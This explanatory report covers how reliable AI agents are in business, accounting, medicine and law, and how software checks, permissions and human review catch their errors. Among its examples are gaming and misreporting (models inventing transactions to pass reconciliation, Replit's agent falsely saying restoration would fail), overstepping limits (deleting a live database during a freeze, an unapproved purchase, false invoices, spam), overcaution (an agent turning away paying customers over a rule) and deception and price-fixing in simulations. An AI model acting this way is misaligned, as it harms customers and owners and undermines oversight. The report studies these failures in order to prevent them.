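Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine, so that different models can be compared on the same year, which isn't possible with a real shop. Each model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and restock the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The run ends if the model can't pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so it also tests whether a model can keep to a plan.

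The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. Claude Opus 4.6, which Futurism reported was ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in early 2026, now ranks eighth with $8,018. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by negotiating or changing suppliers.

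Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. Results also vary a lot between runs. Claude Opus 5 is only $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, and the published margin on its average is $2,094, so the order of those two could easily be due to chance.

A bank balance also doesn't show how a model earned the money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a competition between three models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

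These choices are logical for an agent told to maximise its balance, but they show that a coherent plan can still be one the owner would forbid. Price fixing is illegal in the United States, and a fine could exceed everything the machine earned.

### Real businesses in 2026

Agents have done worse with real customers than in simulations. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing. The agent had $250.50 left, and Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447.

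The company then gave seven leading models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them advertisements. Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices, but the case shows why an agent's access to a billing system needs limits even when the agent has little money.

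Andon Labs began a better-controlled test with newer models on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the revenue.

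| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little. It also applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one whose order it could have filled in time. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up dates of birth on forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth.

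Claude Fable 5.2 placed second, but its five businesses would nearly have covered their costs with a typical rate of sales per click. They turned 1.7% of clicks on their advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, so their 11 sales took about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,640. The businesses spent about $1,710 in total, excluding the expense of filling the extra orders and of running the model.

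The test is weak evidence that models run businesses worse than people do, because no human teams took part and people also rarely make a profit in the first three days of a business. It is better evidence of particular faults, such as misreading a rule, because those don't depend on how many customers arrived.

### How little a short trading run proves

Over a few weeks, luck affects a model's trading returns far more than skill does. Short trading trials are therefore a poor test of an AI's decisions, even though the results are easy to measure in money.

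Suppose a model trades cryptocurrency in a 14-day contest, and its account typically moves 3% a day in either direction. If the daily movements are independent, the typical movement over the contest is 3% × √14, or about 11%. If the model's skill adds an average of 0.1% a day, which would be an excellent result over a year, it adds only 1.4% in 14 days, about one-eighth of the typical movement due to luck.

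For skill to stand out from luck by the usual margin of two standard deviations, the contest has to last about

n = (2σ/μ)² days

where σ is the typical daily movement and μ is the average daily gain from skill. With σ at 3% and μ at 0.1%, n is 60², or 3,600 days, which is nearly ten years. A calmer account that moved by 1% a day would still need 400 days. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

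The more models a test compares, the more likely it is that at least one does well by luck. If six models with no skill traded independently under the same conditions, the chance of at least one gaining 10% or more in 14 days would be about 71%. In practice, models may buy the same assets, so their accounts rise or fall together. Even a high average return may then reflect the market rather than skill. Judging skill requires comparing the results with those of an account that held the same assets with the same amount of borrowed money.

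A short contest can still expose errors that don't depend on luck. An organiser can count orders that break a stated limit, trades based on invented news, and cases where a model buys and sells the same asset for contradictory reasons. A model that makes many such errors is unfit to manage money, even if it makes a profit over the fortnight.

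## How software checks make results more dependable

Memory chips and cables occasionally change a digit, yet computers rarely give wrong results, because they detect and correct such errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can treat a language model the same way, as a part that sometimes fails inside a system that corrects its errors. The system can then be more accurate than the model. Developers build such systems by adding software that looks up facts, runs code, fixes the format of the output, takes a vote among repeated answers and tests results.

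### Looking facts up

Retrieval gives the model text to read, so it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Software searches a collection of documents using the customer's question and adds the best matches to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. This can prevent errors about facts the model never learned or facts that have changed since its training, such as a new tax limit.

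Errors in finding and reading documents remain. Many systems search by meaning, turning each passage into a list of numbers and returning the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. "Refund for order 4417" and "refund for order 4471" mean almost the same thing, so such a search can return another customer's record. A database query for order 4417 returns that order or nothing. An office is safer using exact queries for orders, invoices and customers, and can still search policies and correspondence by meaning.

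Both kinds of error appeared in the accounting tests described earlier. Gemini 3 Flash often cited the wrong documents in FinBalance. Models in APEX-Accounting often used the right documents but reasoned wrongly from them, and better retrieval would not have prevented those errors.

### Calculating with code

The model can write a short program for a calculation and have other software run it. This removes arithmetic errors, however long or unusual the numbers are. In FinBalance, for example, ordinary software produced far more correct balance sheets from DeepSeek Chat's entries than the model did itself.

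A program will also accurately carry out a calculation that is wrong for the task. Suppose a customer returns three items priced at $20 each and bought at a 25% discount. The correct refund is 3 × 20 × 0.75 = $45, but if the model writes a program that applies the discount twice, the result is $33.75. Code also doesn't help a model decide what to record. The models in AccountingBench could run Python, but their books still contained errors.

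Reusing one tested program is safer than having a model write a new one for every invoice, because the model can make a different mistake each time. Even tested code can make small rounding errors with money. Most programming languages store decimals as binary fractions and calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so accounting programs usually count in whole cents or use a special decimal type.

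### Fixed formats

Accounting software needs the details of an invoice in separate fields, such as a supplier number, an amount with two decimal places and an account code from the company's list. A developer can force the model to fill in these fields. At each step, software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The output then always has the right fields, and the model can't invent an account code.

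The model can still choose the wrong code from the list, and a badly designed format can hide its uncertainty. Suppose a model reading a smudged receipt gives "unclear" a probability of 0.5, "42" 0.3 and "45" 0.2. If the format allows only numbers, the software removes "unclear", and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The office receives "42" with no sign that "unclear" was the model's most likely answer. A format for invoices should include a way to report an unreadable field.

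Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding badly formatted replies worked better than repairing them. In early tests on a long puzzle, they used a program that repaired small formatting mistakes, and the model's first two answers to the same step were both wrong much more often than chance would explain. A stricter program, which discarded the reply and requested a new one, reduced the number of these repeated errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were also wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for short replies. A rambling or malformed reply often meant that the model had gone wrong earlier, and forcing it to follow the format would probably have hidden some of that evidence.

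### Repeating and voting

Software can also send the same request several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model reads an invoice correctly 90% of the time, and the software accepts whatever at least two of three runs agree on. If the runs are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

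If the model's errors are random, running it three times on each invoice and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If it misreads the same 10% of invoices every time, all three runs give the same wrong answer and the error rate stays at 10%. The table also includes a case in between, in which the model always misreads 5% of the invoices and makes its other errors at random.

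| Errors that all three runs share | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy after voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 97.2% |
| Half | 90% | 94.2% |
| All | 90% | 90% |

Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is the most likely one. In the earlier refund example, the model gave the correct answer, $45, a probability of only 0.3. The chance that at least two of three runs produce $45 is about 22%, compared with 30% for a single run. The two-answer check described earlier, which abstains when the answers disagree, would stop some of the incorrect refunds.

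Rewording the request between runs or using different models can make shared errors less common, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest. Neither method guarantees that errors will be independent, since different developers train their models on much of the same web text. An office can use past invoices to measure how often two models get the same invoice wrong. If each model is wrong on 10% of the invoices and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 8%, the second model adds little.

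### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used voting to complete more than a million steps in a row without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would make about 1,000 mistakes.

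The researchers turned every move into a separate request. Each request gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, which software copied into the following request. No request contained the growing list of the model's own earlier answers that causes self-conditioning.

For each move, the software collected at least three answers and continued until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

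P(right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The table applies this formula to a model that is right 99.9% of the time on each move.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of completing the puzzle without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning. Voting takes little extra computation on long tasks because requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote multiplies the reliability of every step. At this accuracy, a task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of only four votes.

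The formula assumes that errors are independent, and here they mostly were. When the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, the model never got the same move wrong both times. The full run had exceptions, including one move that needed 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suits this method much better than most work. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move has one right answer, which lets software count identical votes. The researchers also knew every correct move in advance, so they could measure the model's error rate on a sample and calculate the vote lead they needed. They acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the whole puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can follow a plan for a very long time.

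Accounting work doesn't come divided into a million equally simple steps. Reading one field on one invoice is the closest bookkeeping equivalent to a single move in the puzzle, but some month-end decisions depend on facts that aren't in the records, and two good explanations of a budget difference won't have the same wording. Voting also takes more model calls when steps are larger, because the more decisions an answer contains, the less often two answers match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from a version that splits up tasks by itself, but they tested it on multiplying large numbers, which also has exact answers.

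### Why a model can prove a theorem and misfile an invoice

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1991. Christopher Sogge conjectured that when a wave focuses, as light does through a lens, extreme focusing can last only a very short time, so at a typical moment the wave is much more spread out. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and that OpenAI's proof covers every dimension.

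A day later, OpenAI had a version in Lean, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Lean takes a precise statement and a proof broken into small logical steps, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules and earlier results. An argument with one gap fails, however convincing it sounds. Scientific American, reporting on an earlier OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow, wrote that Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness".

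With a checker like this, a model can fail very often and still be useful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The pass@k measure described earlier is appropriate here because Lean rejects the failed attempts, which waste only computing time.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and, in its release of 6 October 2026, published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. According to OpenAI, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This was an extraordinary outcome for mathematics, but an accounts office couldn't use a system that produced an answer for only 9% of its invoices.

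The release also shows that results published without a full check may need correction. Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof at the time. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for advanced mathematics. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

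Lean checks a proof only against the statement it is given, so a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. That can be much less work than reading the proof. One result about prime numbers in the October release has a 199-page proof but a nine-line statement in Lean. Sometimes the statement covers less than the papers do. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional spheres that describe infinitely many counterexamples to a famous conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean had accepted a proof of one. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the broader result needs its own check.

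Filing an invoice has neither of these advantages. The office needs the right answer on the first attempt, and no program can check whether an answer is right. Whether a hosting bill is a direct cost of the company's service or a general office expense depends on what the company uses the servers for, which may not be stated on the invoice. If the model made 500 attempts, the office could choose among the answers only by taking a vote.

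Repeated attempts can do harm if the check is imperfect. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 1% of bad entries, and the model keeps submitting bad entries until one passes. The chance that one passes within 100 attempts is 63%. The AccountingBench models did something similar when they invented transactions to pass the reconciliation checks. An office should limit retries and send entries that keep failing to a clerk.

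### A payment run

An office can combine these methods so that the model only proposes payments and ordinary software decides whether they go ahead. Take a company that receives a bill for 12 servers at $85 each, a total of $1,020. The run would work like this:

1. The model reads the bill and fills in a fixed form with the supplier, the invoice and order numbers, each line, the total and the account to charge. It can mark any field as unreadable.
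2. Software looks up the order by its exact number and compares the quantities and prices with the order and the delivery record.
3. Software recalculates the total, searches for an earlier payment of the same invoice, and checks that the debits equal the credits.
4. Software applies the spending limits and sends anything that fails a check to a clerk.
5. Software schedules the payment for the next morning, using the bank details in the company's own supplier list.

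If the model misreads the total as $1,200, the software multiplies 12 by 85, gets $1,020, and stops the payment. If the bill contains a forged notice that the supplier has changed banks, the payment still goes to the account on the list. Each check catches only some errors.

| Check | Error it stops | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the total | a misread digit in the total | a wrong price on the bill |
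| Match the order and delivery | a wrong price, or goods that never arrived | a mistake in the order |
| Search earlier payments | paying the same invoice twice | a bill sent again under a new number |
| Use the stored bank details | a misread or forged account number | a false number already on the list |
| Compare debits and credits | an entry with unequal sides | an entry in the wrong account |
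| Apply limits | an unusually large payment | a small overpayment |

This makes the system more exact than its model. Suppose the model handles 980 of a month's 1,000 invoices correctly. Of the 20 errors, 14 would send money to the wrong supplier, in the wrong amount or twice, and the other six put a cost in the wrong account. Without checks, 98.6% of the payments would be right, below the 99% threshold calculated earlier for automatic payments. Suppose the checks stop 13 of the 14 bad payments, along with 40 good ones from suppliers who round their prices differently. The clerk gets those 53 invoices, and the software pays the other 947 with one wrong payment, so 99.9% of the automatic payments are right.

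The six invoices recorded in the wrong accounts pass every check. If the model charges the $1,020 to software subscriptions instead of hosting costs, the total is still right, the order matches, the debits equal the credits and the supplier receives the correct amount. The error affects only the profit margin, as it did when Claude misfiled a hosting bill in AccountingBench. The software could compare the account with the one used for the supplier's previous bills. This would expose a sudden change, but if the previous bills were also misfiled, it would repeat the mistake.

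The checks also miss timing errors, such as a year's insurance recorded as one month's cost. A bill for legal advice may have no order or delivery record to match it against. The checks can't examine an invoice that the model skipped unless the office compares its records with the supplier's list of unpaid bills. The checks therefore make the payments much more dependable than the accounts.

The payment step needs its own protection against duplicates. If the connection to the bank fails halfway through, the software may not know whether the payment went out, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. Each payment should carry a unique number so the bank can recognise a second request as the same payment.

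### Permissions and actions that can be undone

In the payment run, the model has no access to the bank. Telling a model not to do something is much weaker than removing its access, because an instruction is only text in the model's input and only makes a forbidden command less probable. Other software enforces permissions and blocks a forbidden command however the model came to write it.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing it. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and despite instructions to wait for human approval. The agent's output then stated that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the records.

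Replit responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones, which limits what its agent can reach. Its chief executive, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said the change would "prevent this categorically". The company also improved its system for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, whereas a better model might only have followed the freeze more often. The recovery also depended on ordinary software that kept the old data, and it would have been quicker if Lemkin had not had to question the agent's false statement first.

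In the other well-known case of 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. Rabanser and colleagues recount that it bought groceries through Instacart for $31.43, although OpenAI had designed it to ask the user before any purchase. A payment service that blocked every order until the user pressed a button would have prevented this, whatever the model wrote. The agent also didn't need a payment card to search for eggs.

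A narrower permission would also have stopped the false invoices that Qwen 3.8 sent to strangers in the 2026 business trial described earlier. A billing system that required the number of an accepted order would have rejected every one. Without that check, Bottleneck Labs could cancel the invoices only after people had received them.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests could have revealed these weaknesses before release, for example by checking whether an agent still obeys "do not delete the database" when someone rewords the instruction. Such tests are useful for estimating how often an agent fails, but they can't rule out a rare failure. Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% would otherwise get a high average.

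Limits reduce the damage from errors even when nobody can make the errors rarer. Suppose an office caps automatic payments at $2,000 each and $20,000 a day. A model that goes wrong overnight can cost the office at most $20,000 before staff arrive, and less if they can cancel payments that haven't gone out. The daily cap matters as much as the cap on each payment, because an agent can get around the second by splitting a $5,000 bill into three smaller payments.

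## What human review catches and misses

In the payment example, six invoices recorded in the wrong accounts passed every software check. A clerk who knows what the company uses its servers for could spot the mistake, which is why offices often have a person do the final check. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit called automation bias. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

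### Why a good draft is hard to check

Clumsy sentences and typing errors in a colleague's hurried letter often show a reviewer where to look harder, but a model writes a wrong amount as smoothly as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent wording makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Some of the German trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* named persuasive wording as a source of bias, and three recalled cases where a model's answer could have strongly influenced them.

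Careful review can also seem unnecessary because the drafts are usually right. If 2% of a model's invoice entries are wrong, a clerk who checks every entry carefully finds nothing wrong in 49 out of 50, while a clerk who approves them all unread is right 98% of the time and may not hear about the mistakes for months.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because a reviewer has to already know about a tax deadline to notice that a letter leaves it out. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, gives the same reason why doctors may overlook missing items.

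### Doctors who reviewed a model's work

In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published a test of whether doctors correct a model's mistakes. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each reply before sending it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

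Each error in the AI-drafted replies to patients got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

In a larger experiment from August 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer and its cited sources from an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout, a model with public weights. They rated whether each source supported the assistant's answer, then kept or changed their own.

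The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the assistant's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. That is a clear benefit, but the physicians often failed to catch the assistant's mistakes. According to the published counts, the assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in only 31 of those, about a third. In 44 of the other 61, they had already answered wrongly before seeing the assistant's answer, and in 17 they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

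When a physician was right and the assistant wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the cited sources seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. Citations were still useful overall, because the assistant was right much more often when its sources seemed to support it. The experiment can't show that the citations themselves misled anyone, because the researchers didn't assign them at random. A subtly wrong answer may be more likely to come with sources that seem to support it and also harder for physicians to catch.

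The same counts imply that the assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying every answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another trial in which GPT-4 did well alone, but giving physicians access to it didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, AI advice helped physicians whether it came before or after their own opinion, but the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone. Reviewers can reject good advice as well as bad, so adding one doesn't guarantee a better result than the model's.

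Review works much better when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated a note can remember what they said. The closest office equivalent is a clerk who compares the model's entry with the invoice line by line.

### Experience, explanations and time pressure

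Experience protects reviewers only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest figures. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
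|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without a language model. A more recent simulation used a language model's estimates of breast cancer risk with 20 radiology residents. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that further training had a strong protective effect (an odds ratio of 0.09), but calls for larger groups to confirm it.

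Showing reviewers the reasons for a suggestion doesn't reliably stop them from accepting a wrong one, and the reasons themselves also need checking. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify.

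The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. In a pathology experiment with an AI that wasn't a language model, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in its purest form in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. A trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments, since their notes looked the same with and without its help. But the trial didn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed.

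### When the user isn't an expert

People without medical training have even less knowledge to check a model's answers against. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when laypeople use a model to decide whether they need a doctor. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 UK adults invented situations, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

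The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the three models, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the models chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

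The gap was wider for naming conditions, and the transcripts show where the information was lost.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | less than 34.5% |

The first loss came from people leaving out details that a doctor would have asked about. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message lacked important details, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

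Participants also lost accuracy when choosing among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Some errors could not be seen from within a single conversation. Two people, neither of whom could see the other's answer, described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

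The models date from 2024. Newer ones contain more medical knowledge and may produce better questions, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether that will help real users. They also found that conversations with simulated patients, played by another model, went better than those with people and predicted people's results poorly. A company that tests its assistant only on simulated customers could likewise miss problems that real customers will have. For example, a taxpayer who forgets to mention a second job can get the wrong advice even if it is correct for the facts given.

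### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the best public record of failed review, because a judge or an opposing lawyer checks what each side files. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of decisions about filings that contain material that AI invented, mostly references to cases that don't exist. The database held 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

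The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as older decisions are added. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but by then it included only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters.

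Most of these people had no lawyer to review anything. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October; 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* involved people representing themselves, and 18% involved lawyers.

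Lawyers can catch an invented case by looking it up in a law report, but asking the same model to confirm it is not an adequate check. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, they stood by the cases when challenged and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023.

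False descriptions of real cases take longer to find than invented cases, because the reviewer has to read the decision. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When told of the error, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

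General warnings haven't been enough either. The American Bar Association issued a formal opinion on these tools in July 2024, but American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Lawyers were also using AI more, so the warnings may still have prevented some cases. Output from paid specialist tools needs checking too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up real documents, though those systems ran on older models.

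Typical penalties are modest. Vaquill AI found that courts ordered a payment in 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries and imposed a professional sanction in 116. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports a more severe outcome, in which a New York judge ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay the people who had found them. Lawyers who admit an error quickly tend to fare better. In 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each, but wrote that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty.

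Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Half were solo practitioners, who often have heavy caseloads and no colleague to read a draft. The database can't show how often review fails, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct or contained errors that nobody noticed. Charlotin thinks the total is small, all things considered.

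### When review pays

Whether a reviewed draft is better than doing the work by hand depends on how much time it saves and what a missed error costs. Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes. Checking a model's draft takes 6 minutes, 10% of drafts are wrong and have to be redone, and the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors. Redoing the wrong drafts adds an average of 3 minutes per task, counting those whose errors surface later. Missed errors affect 2% of tasks, so if each one causes a loss worth L minutes of work,

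cost with review = 6 + 3 + 0.02 × L

For a person working alone with a 0.5% error rate, the expected total is 30 + 0.005 × L, ignoring a few seconds for redoing the rare mistake. For an unchecked draft, it is 3 + 0.1 × L.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Unchecked draft | Reviewed draft | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| 500 minutes | 53 | 19 | 32.5 |
| 5,000 minutes | 503 | 109 | 55 |

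Under these assumptions, checking is worth the time when an error does more harm than losing 75 minutes. When an error does more harm than losing 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours, a person should do the work without the model. Bad wording in an internal memo probably falls below the first threshold, and a tax filing error with a large penalty could exceed the second.

The result depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer misses. Assuming a fifth is optimistic, since physicians in the Biro and Chanda experiments missed about two-thirds. At that rate, if a missed error loses 500 minutes, a reviewed draft takes about 42 minutes on average, including those losses, which is longer than working alone. Drafts are then worthwhile only if a missed error loses less than about 340 minutes, down from 1,400. If it loses 5,000 minutes, the reviewer would have to catch more than 90% of the errors for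 the draft to be worthwhile.

Better drafts need less rework and leave fewer errors for reviewers to miss. If each missed error loses 5,000 minutes, and a newer model or automatic checks cut the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 2%, the average time per reviewed draft, including those losses, drops from 109 minutes to about 27. That is half the average for a person working alone. But reviewers may pay less attention when errors are rare. If they missed half of them, the average would rise to about 57 minutes, and the advantage over a person working alone would be gone.

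Checking can also take much longer than planned. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real patient messages, which found that AI-drafted replies often create more editing work than they save. The drafts were too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant details. In the example with a 500-minute loss, drafts no longer save time when a check takes more than 19.5 minutes.

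An office can measure its miss rate by planting known errors among the drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and counting how many come back uncorrected. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If a clerk misses 4 of 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could be from about 6% to 44%.

The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment wrote down an answer before they saw the model's, so the model's answer had less chance to influence theirs. An office that did the same would lose the time the draft was supposed to save, because it would spend the full 30 minutes on every task and then more time comparing answers. That still makes sense for a few decisions with very large consequences.

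### Who answers for a mistake

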